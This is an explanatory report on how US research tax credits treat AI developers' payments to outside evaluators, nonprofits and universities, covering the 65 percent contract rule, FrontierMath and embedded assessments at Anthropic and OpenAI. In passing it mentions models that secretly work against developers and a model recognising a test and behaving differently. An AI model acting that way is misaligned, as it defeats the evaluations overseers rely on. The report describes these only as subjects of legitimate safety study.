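# Tax credits for AI developers' payments to outside evaluators, nonprofits and universities

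## The research credit and the question of outside payments

Companies that develop advanced AI models pay outside evaluators, nonprofits and university laboratories to test their models and safeguards and to study how to make the models safe. Since 1981 the United States has offered companies a federal income tax credit for research spending, now in section 41 of the Internal Revenue Code. Certain payments to outside organisations count toward that credit, at different rates and on different conditions. Proposals for a separate AI safety credit do not settle whether such payments should count.

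### Deductions, credits and the case for subsidy

A corporation pays federal income tax of 21 percent on its taxable income, which is roughly its revenue less its expenses. A deduction is an expense that the company may subtract before calculating the tax, so a $10 million deduction reduces its tax bill by 21 percent of that amount, or $2.1 million. A credit reduces the tax bill directly, so a $1 million credit saves $1 million.

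Businesses can generally deduct their ordinary costs, including outside services. A developer that hires an outside evaluator can therefore normally deduct the fee, much as it would its own engineers' pay. The research credit comes on top of the deduction but covers only some spending, and unlike the deduction, it depends partly on who receives the money.

Governments subsidise research mainly because the firm that pays for it cannot keep all the benefits. *Federal Research Tax Credit* (Guenther, 2022), a report for the US Congress, lists the usual ways others benefit, which economists call spillovers: rivals take a new product apart to see how it works, scientists change employers, general technical knowledge grows, and customers get better goods for less than they would have been willing to pay. Most of the estimates gathered in the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research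 and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026) put the return to society at two to four times the return to the firm, and one reaches twenty times. A firm that weighs only its own return will therefore spend less on research than is best for society, and a subsidy can lead it to spend more.

Research can also have a negative spillover, because firms racing to be first with the same invention may together spend more than it is worth. The Congressional Research Service judges that the positive spillovers outweigh this one, but its judgement concerns business research on average. It finds little evidence to guide Congress on which industries or kinds of research deserve extra help. The general case for the credit therefore does not settle whether AI evaluation deserves more or less than the standard rate.

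### The four credits in section 41

Most of the research credit depends on one quantity, a company's qualified research expenses. Under section 41, the Internal Revenue Code's *Credit for Increasing Research Activities*, these are:

- the wages of employees who do, supervise or directly support qualified research;
- supplies for that research;
- rent for computers used in it;
- a percentage, usually 65, of what the company pays outside researchers, known as a contract research expense.

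The credit does not cover equipment that loses value over time, such as chips that a developer buys for its own data centre, but it can cover rented computing. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 6765* (2025), the guide to claiming the credit, require the rented machines to be off the company's premises and the company not to be their operator or primary user. A developer that rents a whole cluster for itself may well be its primary user and so fail to qualify. In 2014, the latest year with data, wages made up about 70 percent of all qualified research expenses and contract research about 15 percent.

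**The regular credit** is 20 percent of qualified research expenses above a base amount. To find the base, a company multiplies its average revenue over the previous four years by a fixed percentage, which reflects the share of revenue it spent on research in an earlier period. A company that first had both revenue and research expenses after 1983 starts with an assumed 3 percent and gradually moves to a percentage based on its own record. The base must be at least half of the current year's qualified research expenses. The Congressional Research Service estimates that this floor applies to 98 percent of corporations, which makes the regular credit worth 10 percent of their qualified research expenses.

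**The alternative simplified credit** is one a company can choose instead of the regular credit, and its formula doesn't use revenue. The credit is 14 percent of the amount by which the company's qualified research expenses exceed half their average over the previous three years. If the company had no such expenses in any one of those years, the credit is 6 percent of the current year's expenses. Companies claimed $7.8 billion under this formula in 2014, 73 percent more than under the regular one. It requires fewer old records and also suits fast-growing firms. The regular credit is at most 10 percent of the current year's qualified research expenses, and the simplified credit exceeds that when the three-year average is below about 57 percent of those expenses.

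**The basic research credit** is 20 percent of a corporation's cash payments, above a floor, to universities and similar bodies for research without a specific commercial objective. **The energy research credit** is 20 percent of payments to certain nonprofit energy research consortia, with no floor. An AI developer's safety work would rarely be energy research, but Congress has been willing in this case to apply a flat credit, the most generous of the four designs, to shared research outside the firm. A company may claim either credit alongside whichever main credit it uses.

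Congress's tax estimators expect the four parts of the research credit to cost a total of $188.9 billion over fiscal years 2025 to 2029, which makes the credit the second-largest tax break for corporations.

### What an extra $10 million earns

Take a profitable US developer, founded after 1983, that uses the alternative simplified credit. Suppose it has qualified research expenses of $100 million every year. In one year only, it spends an extra $10 million on the wages of its own researchers, and then it goes back to $100 million. Its credit each year is:

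credit = 14% × (this year's expenses − ½ × average of the previous three years' expenses)

| | Qualified research expenses | Half of three-year average | Credit | Change from the extra $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra spending | $100m | $50m | $7.00m | – |
| Year 1 | $110m | $50m | $8.40m | +$1.40m |
| Year 2 | $100m | $51.67m | $6.77m | −$0.23m |
| Year 3 | $100m | $51.67m | $6.77m | −$0.23m |
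| Year 4 | $100m | $51.67m | $6.77m | −$0.23m |
| Year 5 | $100m | $50m | $7.00m | 0 |

The extra $10 million of spending earns a first-year credit of $1.4 million, or 14 percent. It also counts toward the three-year average in each of the next three years, raising that average by a third of $10 million. The company must subtract half of the average, so the base rises by $1.67 million a year. This reduces the credit by 14 percent of that amount, which is about $0.23 million a year, or $0.7 million over the three years. The lasting gain is therefore $1.4 million − $0.7 million = $0.7 million.

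The $100 million in the table is only an example. Any steady level of spending gives the same differences, provided the company never falls below half its average. The losses come later than the gain, so they are worth slightly less in year-1 dollars. At the 6.82 percent interest rate that the Congressional Research Service uses, they come to about $0.61 million. That leaves a net gain of $0.79 million, which matches the service's figure of about 8 percent for the credit's effective rate.

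The same effect shrinks the credit for a developer that spends the extra $10 million every year. Its additional credit is $1.4 million in the first year, $1.17 million in the second, $0.93 million in the third, and $0.7 million a year from the fourth year on. The long-run subsidy for a standing research programme is therefore 7 percent, half the 14 percent rate.

Congress included a base because it wanted to pay only for research that firms would not have done without the credit. In the original 1981 credit, the base was normally the firm's average spending over the previous three years. A firm that raised its spending for one year therefore had a higher base for the next three, and later gave back everything it had gained except the benefit of having the money early. Congress dropped that formula in 1989, but in 2006 it created the alternative simplified credit, which uses half the three-year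 average as its base.

It is doubtful that the base measures what firms would have spent on research without the credit. Guenther holds that a credit for increases in spending is generally more efficient than a flat one, but concedes there is no evidence that the base measures this accurately. According to the later Congressional Research Service report, the current credit targets additional research no better than a flat credit of about 8.2 percent would. A new credit for outside payments that copied the existing base would therefore take on its complexity without much assurance of additional spending.

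The credit seems to raise research overall, but the size of the increase is uncertain. Older studies, which Guenther reviews, found about one dollar of added research per dollar of credit. Newer studies find firms more responsive, and using the range of estimates, the Congressional Research Service calculates that the credit raises business research spending by 8.6 to 34.3 percent. These figures cover all business research, of which outside contracts are a small part. Some of the measured increase may also be higher pay, because most qualified research expenses are wages and a company can claim the credit on raises for the same people doing the same work.

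### The overlap with the deduction

The developer also deducts the $10 million. For tax years that began in 2022, 2023 and 2024, companies had to spread deductions for research over five years. A 2025 tax act, Public Law 119-21, ended that requirement for research done in the United States. Section 174A of the Internal Revenue Code, *Domestic Research or Experimental Expenditures*, now allows a company to deduct such spending at once, including software development costs, for tax years beginning after December 31, 2024. The company can instead capitalise certain costs and spread the deduction over at least 60 months.

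The same act restored an older rule against taking both the full deduction and the full credit on the same dollars. Section 280C of the Internal Revenue Code gives the company two ways to comply. It can take the whole $1.4 million credit and cut its research deductions by the same amount, which adds $0.294 million in tax at the 21 percent rate. Or it can keep the full deduction and take a credit 21 percent smaller. Either way, the company nets $1.106 million. More than 90 percent of corporations chose the smaller credit in 2014, the latest year with data.

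With the deduction included, the developer's first-year tax bill is $3.206 million lower than if it had kept the $10 million as taxable profit. The deduction accounts for $2.1 million of that, about two thirds, and the credit for the other $1.106 million. Multiplying a credit by 0.79 gives the amount the company keeps, but credits are easier to compare before that step, so $1.4 million and $0.7 million remain the reference figures for the $10 million example.

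### Developers with little or no tax to pay

The research credit is nonrefundable, so it can reduce the tax a company owes, but the Treasury does not pay out any part the company cannot use. It is one of 41 business credits subject to a combined limit, which the Congressional Research Service's *The General Business Credit* (2026) sets out. Leaving aside minimum taxes and other credits, a corporation can use these credits to cover its first $25,000 of tax and three quarters of the rest. A developer that owes $100 million could therefore use about $75 million of credits that year. It may carry unused credits back one year or forward up to 20.

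A loss-making developer that also owed no tax in the previous year can only carry the credit forward, for up to 20 years. At the same 6.82 percent interest rate, a $1.4 million credit that a company first uses five years later is worth about $1 million today. A company that never makes a taxable profit within the 20 years gets no credit. Very small young firms can set up to $500,000 a year of research credit against their payroll taxes, but only if their annual revenue is under $5 million. The leading AI developers have far more revenue than that.

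Outsiders can't easily tell how many AI developers could use a credit immediately. Anthropic, founded in 2021, first published detailed accounts in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. Of that, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge for the increased value of notes the company had issued. Its operating loss was $693 million, and it made a profit of $1.6 billion on an adjusted measure that excludes stock-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions. None of these figures is taxable income, which is calculated under different rules, so a company can report a large loss and still owe tax, or report a profit and owe none.

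A higher credit rate would do little for the current budgets of developers that owe no tax, because they would accumulate more unused credits. Congress could change that by making the credit refundable, which the Congressional Research Service lists as a possible reform.

### The same $10 million, paid to someone else

In the example, the developer owes enough tax to use its credit at once, and the work it pays for counts as qualified research, which broadly means technical experimentation aimed at a new or improved product or process. Some testing might not qualify, because Congress excluded routine quality-control testing and any research on a product after its commercial production begins. A developer that commissions tests of a model already on sale might have to convince the IRS that they qualify.

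The developer could instead pay the same $10 million for the same work to a company that evaluates models, a university laboratory, or a research body that several developers support together. It could also pay an organisation that is independent on paper but answers to the developer in practice. Which of these payments earn a credit now, which should, and on what conditions?

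## How AI developers support outside evaluation and research today

An AI developer with $10 million to spend on outside safety work could not give it to METR, one of the best-known evaluators of advanced models. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It accepts no funding from AI companies, though it makes significant use of free access to their models. Other evaluators charge fees, and many university researchers depend on grants. Developers' support for outside work takes four main forms:

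- Fee for service: the developer buys a defined piece of work, such as a test of one model, and a contract settles who may use the results.
- Grant or gift: the developer gives money toward research that the recipient has proposed, or toward its general costs, and gets no specified product in return.
- Pooled fund: several payers put money into one pot, and no single payer decides who receives it. The AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is the main example.
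- Access or compute without cash: the developer lets an evaluator use its models, records, machines or offices, and pays it nothing.

One relationship can combine several of these. OpenAI, for example, treats free use of its models as a way of paying an assessor.

### Evaluation for a fee

OpenAI offers every outside assessor direct payment, credits for using its models, or both, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). No payment depends on the results. Some assessors decline compensation, but OpenAI doesn't name them or disclose how much the others receive.

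Irregular, a for-profit company that sells AI security assessments, is the most likely commercial recipient of developers' payments. It assessed GPT-5, and OpenAI lists its report among those published after OpenAI checked them for confidentiality and accuracy. However, OpenAI does not give a price for the assessment or confirm that Irregular charged for it.

OpenAI asks outside assessors to do three kinds of work. Some run their own tests on early versions of a model, including versions with fewer safeguards. Others only review OpenAI's methods. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model that anyone can download and retrain, it retrained the model itself to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outsiders have the hardware to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI asked them to criticise the design and changed the procedure in response. A third group, subject experts,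 try out tasks from their own field and answer survey questions about how much the model helped. All three kinds of work are useful, but the first group's tests look much more like the technical experimentation that the research credit rewards than the experts' survey answers do.

OpenAI also published what it calls illustrative extracts from its contracts. They let the assessor use its own work for non-commercial research, publication and teaching, either because the assessor keeps that right or because OpenAI owns the work and licenses the use back. OpenAI must approve any publication in writing beforehand. The assessor's work also counts as OpenAI's confidential information, for two years in most cases and for longer if it is a trade secret. An evaluator on these terms would have trouble reusing a test it had built for OpenAI in paid work for a rival. The terms also matter for tax because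 the research credit depends partly on who bears the cost of research and who has rights in the results.

Nonprofits charge fees as well. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that studies trends in AI, is funded mostly by donations but also does contract work for developers. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025. The institute tries to charge at least what an industry consultant would, to avoid accidentally subsidising its clients, and puts any profit into its public research. *Funders* gives exact sums for most large donations, such as $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026, but none for the institute's work with companies.

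### FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over a developer's payment to an outside organisation also involved Epoch AI. In November 2024 it released FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred original and very difficult mathematics problems, with contributions from more than 60 mathematicians. Epoch kept the problems private so that no developer could train a model on them, and the leading models of the time solved fewer than 2 percent. The paper introducing the benchmark did not mention OpenAI.

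On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a math benchmark developed by Epoch AI. The same day, Epoch posted a new version of the FrontierMath paper that thanked OpenAI for its support.

The terms came out in January 2025, after a user complained on the forum LessWrong that many contributors had not known of OpenAI's role. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems, and it had the text and solutions of most of them. Epoch's contract had barred it from revealing OpenAI's funding or access until around the o3 launch. OpenAI's promise not to train its models on the problems was only verbal.

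Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch, replied on the forum that the institute had made a mistake and should have bargained harder for the right to tell its contributors. Epoch then published the ownership terms and said that it was completing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see. In April 2025 it tested the public version of o3, which solved about 10 percent. The difference from the December result has ordinary explanations: OpenAI had probably used more computing power, the set of problems had changed, and the public model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems. But until January, readers of OpenAI's December result could not have known that the company owned most of the problems.

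Epoch AI now promises to disclose any industry sponsorship and any agreement that gives a company access to data. Before accepting a project, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over what it publishes. It still works with OpenAI, which engaged it in 2026 to audit FrontierMath's data and build a verifier for a newer set of unsolved problems. Other funders include Coefficient Giving, which gave $70,000 in March 2025 to improve the benchmark, and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, which backed the pilot of the unsolved set.

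OpenAI's payment for FrontierMath was a genuine fee for service. Epoch was a separate organisation with its own donors, and it produced something that other researchers wanted. The payment would have qualified under a tax rule that required only that the recipient be independent of the payer and do real research. The problems were the secrecy and OpenAI's access to the answers. Requiring the funder and its access to be made public from the first day would have ended the secrecy with almost no effort, but OpenAI would still have had the answers unless Epoch kept a set of questions from it.

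### Grants to universities and nonprofits

Developers have also funded research that applicants proposed themselves. In December 2023 OpenAI and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt announced the Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million programme for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI chose which projects to fund. University laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and other research costs. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, five months after announcing the grants.

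The programme's budget happens to match the $10 million example. It would support five laboratories at the maximum grant or a hundred at the minimum. A tax rule that required a separate agreement and separate records for each payment would be much more burdensome for a hundred grants than for five.

OpenAI's nonprofit arm made a grant to Duke University for work on whether AI can predict people's moral judgements, part of an award worth $1 million over three years. A nonprofit generally owes no income tax on its charitable activities, so a tax credit would give it no reason to donate more. A credit could, however, encourage OpenAI's taxable business to make the same kind of grant.

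### Access without cash

The most prominent new arrangements of late 2026 put outside evaluators inside a developer's offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. Anthropic gave the team's six members company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company can require some redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting company Accenture. Its evaluators other than METR get less access and weaker rights to publish.

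A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. They are METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that examines model behaviour; and Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside a model as it runs. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes earlier principles in which OpenAI said it wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them.

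| Arrangement | Cash from the developer | Support in kind | Developer's say over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | None | Employee-like access, equipment and workspace for six people | No veto, but can require redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | None | Versions and records of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Can redact confidential information and request delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | None | A handful of models, compute, devices and workspace | Can request redactions; bars results on internal-only models |
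| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | OpenAI's 2025 policy is to offer pay | Models, training records, tools and compute for a team of six | Can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI's 2025 policy is to offer pay | Access for analysing the inner workings of models | Can redact confidential information and request delay |

In each case the developer agreed voluntarily and had a say in who would do the work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists the terms in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve each member of the visiting team and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It also decides on any request for further access, though Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce has editorial control over its report, and a committee of the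 OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted version. The announcement does not specify who would own a new test that Transluce's staff wrote on OpenAI's machines.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI covers conversations as well as documents. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo may publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this freedom to explain the limits of its work as essential to the agreement.

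Goodfire's role is less like an audit because its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to monitor and debug training. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A sale would have changed the tax question, since Goodfire would no longer have been an outside evaluator.

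Critics think OpenAI's version falls short of the employee-like access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Transluce warned that its own access was not comparable to an employee's.

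How much the public learns from an outside review depends on what the developer redacts as well as on the right to publish. METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was done under older terms that allowed Anthropic to veto the review or redact any part of it, but Anthropic redacted nothing. METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out two weeks later. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

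The reviews probably differed because the first drew only on a report Anthropic had written, while the second drew on company secrets. Deeper access lets an evaluator report more, but it also exposes more that the developer will want to hide. A tax credit that required full publication might therefore push developers toward shallow assessments. A more realistic rule would require that the evaluator be free to publish its conclusions and to state what the developer removed and how much that mattered.

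Several developers can also give an evaluator access without any payment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR judged that, apart from cases noted in the report, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions.

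A credit for payments to outsiders would not apply to arrangements like these, because they involve no payment. The developer still bears costs, mainly for computing and staff time. Some of the staff time might count as in-house research, but the cost of the developer's own chips would not.

Congress could let in-kind support count toward the tax credit, but it would need a way to value that support. Suppose a developer gives an evaluator model credits that have a list price of $10 million but cost the developer $4 million to supply. A tax credit based on the list price would reward $6 million of spending that never took place. If the tax credit were based on cost instead, the government would have to trust or audit the developer's own figure for its computing costs.

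### The case for refusing developers' money

METR believes independent funding helps keep its research accurate and is crucial to its freedom to choose what to study. Its rule also covers donations made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction. As announced, Transluce's refusal is narrower, covering only payment to the organisation and its staff for this pilot. Both policies reflect a familiar concern in auditing, that a firm that hires its own examiner can also replace one whose findings it dislikes. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, has tested this concern directly.

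Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Even an unpaid evaluator can fall short of that standard. METR, for example, needs the free model use that developers give it, and a developer could withdraw that as easily as it could cancel a contract. Epoch AI invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio, so a rule against equity would have to specify whether indirect or very small holdings count.

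The argument for accepting the money is that evaluation is expensive and someone has to pay for it. OpenAI says it offers everyone compensation because it wants the field to be well funded and able to last. METR's founder, Beth Barnes (elizabethbarnes on the Effective Altruism Forum), has said that METR must compete with the leading developers for people who can assess increasingly complex safety arguments. In a progress report, METR (2025) said that each of its main lines of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026, so the $10 million in the running example would have covered two of them.

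METR refuses developers' money, but its *Updates* record that by August 2026 it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. This is strong evidence that a serious evaluator can grow without developers' money. It is weaker evidence about other evaluators, because METR is unusually prominent and donors can support only so many organisations at that level. For a new evaluator with no reputation and no large donor, a developer's contract may be the only quick way to hire staff.

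A tax credit would make paid evaluators cheaper to hire, but it could not lower METR's price, because METR already charges developers nothing. Some developers might then shift work toward organisations that depend on their fees. That shift might be small, since working with METR mostly requires developers to share confidential information and commit staff time, and the credit would not reduce either demand. The larger effect would probably be more work for commercial evaluators and for nonprofits that do contract work, such as Epoch, if developers responded to the lower price.

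## Hiring an evaluation company and the 65 percent rule

A developer that pays a commercial evaluator can already get a credit for part of the fee. Section 41(b)(3)(A) of the Internal Revenue Code counts 65 percent of what a company pays for qualified research to anyone other than its own employees. If the developer in the example pays its $10 million to an unrelated US company to test its next model before release, $6.5 million becomes a contract research expense. The first-year credit is 14 percent of that, or $0.91 million.

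After the usual reductions in the next three years, the developer keeps $0.455 million, compared with $0.7 million if it had spent the same sum on wages. A developer that paid the fee every year would eventually receive a subsidy of 4.55 percent of the fee.

### What the contract must provide

The detailed rules are in the IRS's *Qualified research expenses*, also known as Treasury Regulation 1.41-2. The fee counts only if the developer pays it under an agreement that meets three conditions:

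- The parties make the agreement before the research takes place.
- The evaluator does the research on the developer's behalf.
- The developer must pay even if the research fails.

When a release is close, the evaluator may start testing before the agreement is signed, and the developer may then be unable to count the part of the fee that covers the early work. Paying in advance doesn't bring the credit forward. If the developer pays the whole $10 million in December and the evaluator does half the work the following year, $3.25 million counts in each year.

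A company can't count any part of the fee that depends on the research succeeding. In the IRS's examples, a company that owes $300 whether or not the research succeeds can count $195. A company that owes $200 for costs, plus $100 only if the research succeeds, can count $130, even if the research succeeds and it pays the full $300. A developer that split its $10 million into an $8 million fee and a $2 million success bonus would therefore count $5.2 million and get a first-year credit of $0.728 million.

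Moeller (2021), a tax lawyer who has traced the history of these rules, explains that they give the credit to whoever would lose money if the research failed. A client that pays only for success is buying a finished product, and the evaluator bears the risk, so the evaluator may be able to claim a credit of its own.

A flat fee doesn't automatically meet this condition. In a case involving the engineering firm Geosyntec, the court treated research under fixed-fee contracts as the firm's own and research under capped cost-plus contracts as funded by its clients. Since the rules for payers and researchers mirror each other, a client with one of those fixed-fee contracts would have had trouble counting its payments toward the credit. Chodorow and Ledgerwood (2017), who had worked for Geosyntec as consultants, argue in *An Economic Evaluation of Funding for Research Tax Credits* that the court's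 approach doesn't fully assess how contract terms divide the risk of failure. A developer is safest with a contract under which it owes the fee for carrying out the tests, whether or not they produce a usable answer.

### Why Congress chose 65 percent

Congress set the 65 percent figure in 1981. The House committee report on that year's tax bill, which Tax Notes reproduces, gives no reason for the percentage. It is much more explicit about research a company does itself, for which the company can't count overhead, general administration or indirect wages, such as the pay of staff who prepare the scientists' salary checks.

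According to Moeller, the Senate's version of the credit covered only wages, including wages that a company reimbursed to an outside researcher, so a client might have had to track its contractor's payroll. The House replaced that test with a rule of thumb that treats 65 percent of a research contract as costs that would qualify if the company did the research itself, and the other 35 percent as overhead, profit and the like.

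This is an inference from the sequence of bills, but a later regulation supports it. A researcher with outside funding has to subtract that funding from its own qualified expenses. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Qualified research for taxable years beginning before January 1, 1986*, it must subtract at least 65 percent of the funding, even if it can show that it spent much of the money on other things. The Treasury seems to have used the same rough estimate of how much of a research payment goes to qualified expenses.

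### Whether the rule disfavours outside work

If Moeller is right, the 65 percent rule was an attempt to treat inside and outside research alike. The gap between $0.91 million and $1.4 million exaggerates the difference in treatment, because it assumes that the developer spends its in-house $10 million entirely on researchers' wages. Researchers also need offices, administrators, benefits and equipment. The Treasury Department's *Research and Experimentation (R&E) Credit* confirms that a company can't count its research department's overhead or the depreciation of its equipment. The Congressional Research Service lists rent and utilities among qualifying costs, but the regulation, which is the better authority, treats ordinary utilities as a general expense.

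When a company hires an outside contractor, 65 percent of the whole research fee counts, including the part that covers the contractor's overhead. In one of the IRS's examples, a contractor spends $90 on labour, $20 on supplies, $50 on depreciation and $40 on overhead, and adds $100 to the bill. The client pays $300 and counts $195. If the client had done the work itself at the same cost, it would have spent $200 and counted only the $110 for labour and supplies, or 55 percent. In this example, the rule favours hiring the contractor.

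The break-even point is an in-house project in which 65 percent of the cost counts. AI safety work can fall on either side of it. Consider two invented projects that would each cost the developer $10 million in-house:

| | Mostly staff | Heavy use of the developer's own chips |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' wages | $8.5m | $4.5m |
| Depreciation and power for its own chips | – | $4m |
| Other overhead | $1.5m | $1.5m |
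| Amount that counts | $8.5m | $4.5m |
| First-year credit in-house | $1.19m | $0.63m |
| First-year credit on a $10m outside fee | $0.91m | $0.91m |

The second column favors outside evaluators, but few of them have the hardware for such a project. If the evaluator uses the developer's chips, the developer bears that cost and still can't count it toward the credit. The fee then pays mainly for people, as in the first column. A developer that already has offices and administrators may also add researchers with little new overhead, which would further raise the in-house credit on an extra project.

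So the rule probably disfavours outside evaluation when the main cost is skilled staff. On a $10 million fee, the developer can lose at most $0.49 million of first-year credit, or $0.245 million of lasting gain. The lasting loss is about 2.5 percent of the fee, which is unlikely to deter a developer that wants an outside opinion.

Two smaller rules also favour in-house work. If at least 80 percent of an employee's pay is for qualified research, all of it counts, while a contract must be split exactly between qualified research and other work. A developer that has not yet started selling anything can count in-house research aimed at a future business but not contract research, so it would get a credit for its own safety team but not for an outside evaluator.

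### The orphan drug precedent

Congress has made exceptions to the 65 percent figure. The orphan drug credit, in section 45C of the Internal Revenue Code, gives companies 25 percent of the cost of clinical testing for drugs that treat rare diseases. It uses section 41's definitions but counts 100 percent of payments to outside testers. Section 41 also has higher percentages for certain research consortia and some energy research. Two bills in the 2007–2008 Congress would have raised the general figure to 80 percent (Congressional Research Service 2006, in an update to an earlier report), but Congress kept it at 65.

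If 100 percent of the evaluator's fee counted, the developer would get the same $1.4 million first-year credit and $0.7 million lasting gain as it does for wages. Copying the orphan drug credit in full would be more generous because that credit has no base. A 25 percent credit on $10 million would be worth $2.5 million, with no reduction in later years.

The analogy is partly reasonable, because drug companies rely heavily on hospitals and specialist firms to run their trials, and a 65 percent rule would have cut the credit for this central part of the work. It would do the same to a credit meant to encourage outside AI evaluation. But a 100 percent rule also subsidises the contractor's overhead and profit, while the developer's own overhead still earns no credit. That difference would be an odd reason to hire a contractor for ordinary product research. It is easier to defend for evaluation,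 where the developer is paying partly for the evaluator to be a separate organisation.

Changing the percentage alone would probably not increase evaluation much. It would cut the long-run cost of a recurring fee by about 2.6 percent. If evaluation responds to price as much as business research does in the Congressional Research Service's range of estimates, spending on it would rise by roughly 3 to 10 percent.

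### The evaluator's freedom to publish

For tax purposes, an evaluator works "on behalf of" the developer if the developer has a right to the results, even a nonexclusive one. The evaluator can publish its findings, keep ownership of its tests and run them on a rival's model, and the developer can still count the fee toward the credit. Even if the evaluator plans to publish everything, the contract should expressly give the developer a right to use the results, because access to a public report may not be enough.

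The credit therefore neither encourages nor discourages secrecy. The $10 million would count the same if the developer had to approve every publication, as in OpenAI's sample terms, or if the contract barred the evaluator from revealing who had paid, as Epoch AI's contract for FrontierMath did for a time. The 65 percent rule doesn't require the evaluator to be independent, except that it excludes the developer's own employees and has special rules for payments within a corporate group.

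### What "success" means when a model is dangerous

The requirement to pay even if the research fails seems to protect independent evaluators, since their fees shouldn't depend on what they find. How well it protects them depends on what counts as success.

The regulation refers to the success of the research, not the product. Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon and shows that it could. That is bad news for the developer, but the research succeeded because it answered the question. It would have failed if it had produced no answer, perhaps because the testing software broke or the model recognised the test and behaved differently. To count the whole fee, the developer must owe it in all of these cases.

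Suppose the contract adds a $1 million bonus if the evaluator finds the model safe. A rule on independence should exclude this kind of payment first, but the regulation doesn't clearly do so. The developer could argue that the bonus doesn't depend on the success of the research, because the research would have succeeded whichever answer it gave. The IRS could reply that the parties defined success as a finding that the model is safe. None of the regulation's examples covers such a fee. The IRS's position is more sensible, but the developer's is closer to the regulation's wording.

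A bonus for every serious flaw the evaluator finds is much more clearly a payment for success, so it would not count. Bounties paid to outsiders only when they break a model's safeguards would not count either. Yet both give people a reason to look hard for problems. The rule was designed to identify who bears the risk of failed research, and it is poorly suited to identifying biased evaluators.

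A credit for evaluation could address the bonus by excluding any fee that rises when the findings are favourable. The evaluator would still hope for another contract next year, and that incentive need not appear in any written agreement.

### Services, gifts and free access

However well the contract is drafted, a payment qualifies only if the work is research or direct support for it. In the IRS's examples, a company that hires a temporary secretary for $400 to type up laboratory results can count $260, but a company that pays an outside accountant to keep the books for the same research project can count nothing. The typing directly supports the research, whereas accounting is general administration, which wouldn't count if an employee did it either.

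A developer that pays a firm to write software for running safety tests has a strong claim to the credit, because another of the examples allows 65 percent of a payment for software that analyses research results. An auditor who checks whether the developer followed its own safety policy looks more like the accountant. Section 41 also excludes management studies, routine data collection and research in the social sciences. A study of whether long conversations with a chatbot worsen users' delusions could count as social science, even though it concerns the product's safety.

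Whether the work qualifies also depends on its purpose. Tests used to guide retraining or improve safeguards clearly aim at a better product, whereas an assessment done only to help the public judge a finished model's safety does not. The developer could still argue that it would change the model in response to any serious finding. The purpose requirement is a bigger problem for public-interest evaluation than the 65 percent rule, because it can reduce the credit from $0.91 million to zero.

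Gifts are ineligible for a different reason. If a developer gives an evaluator $10 million and gets no right to the results, the research isn't done on the developer's behalf. For a specific technical project, the parties could fix this by giving the developer a non-exclusive right to use the results, though that would make the gift more like a contract, which some recipients might reasonably dislike. Money for the evaluator's general running costs would still be ineligible because it doesn't pay for particular research.

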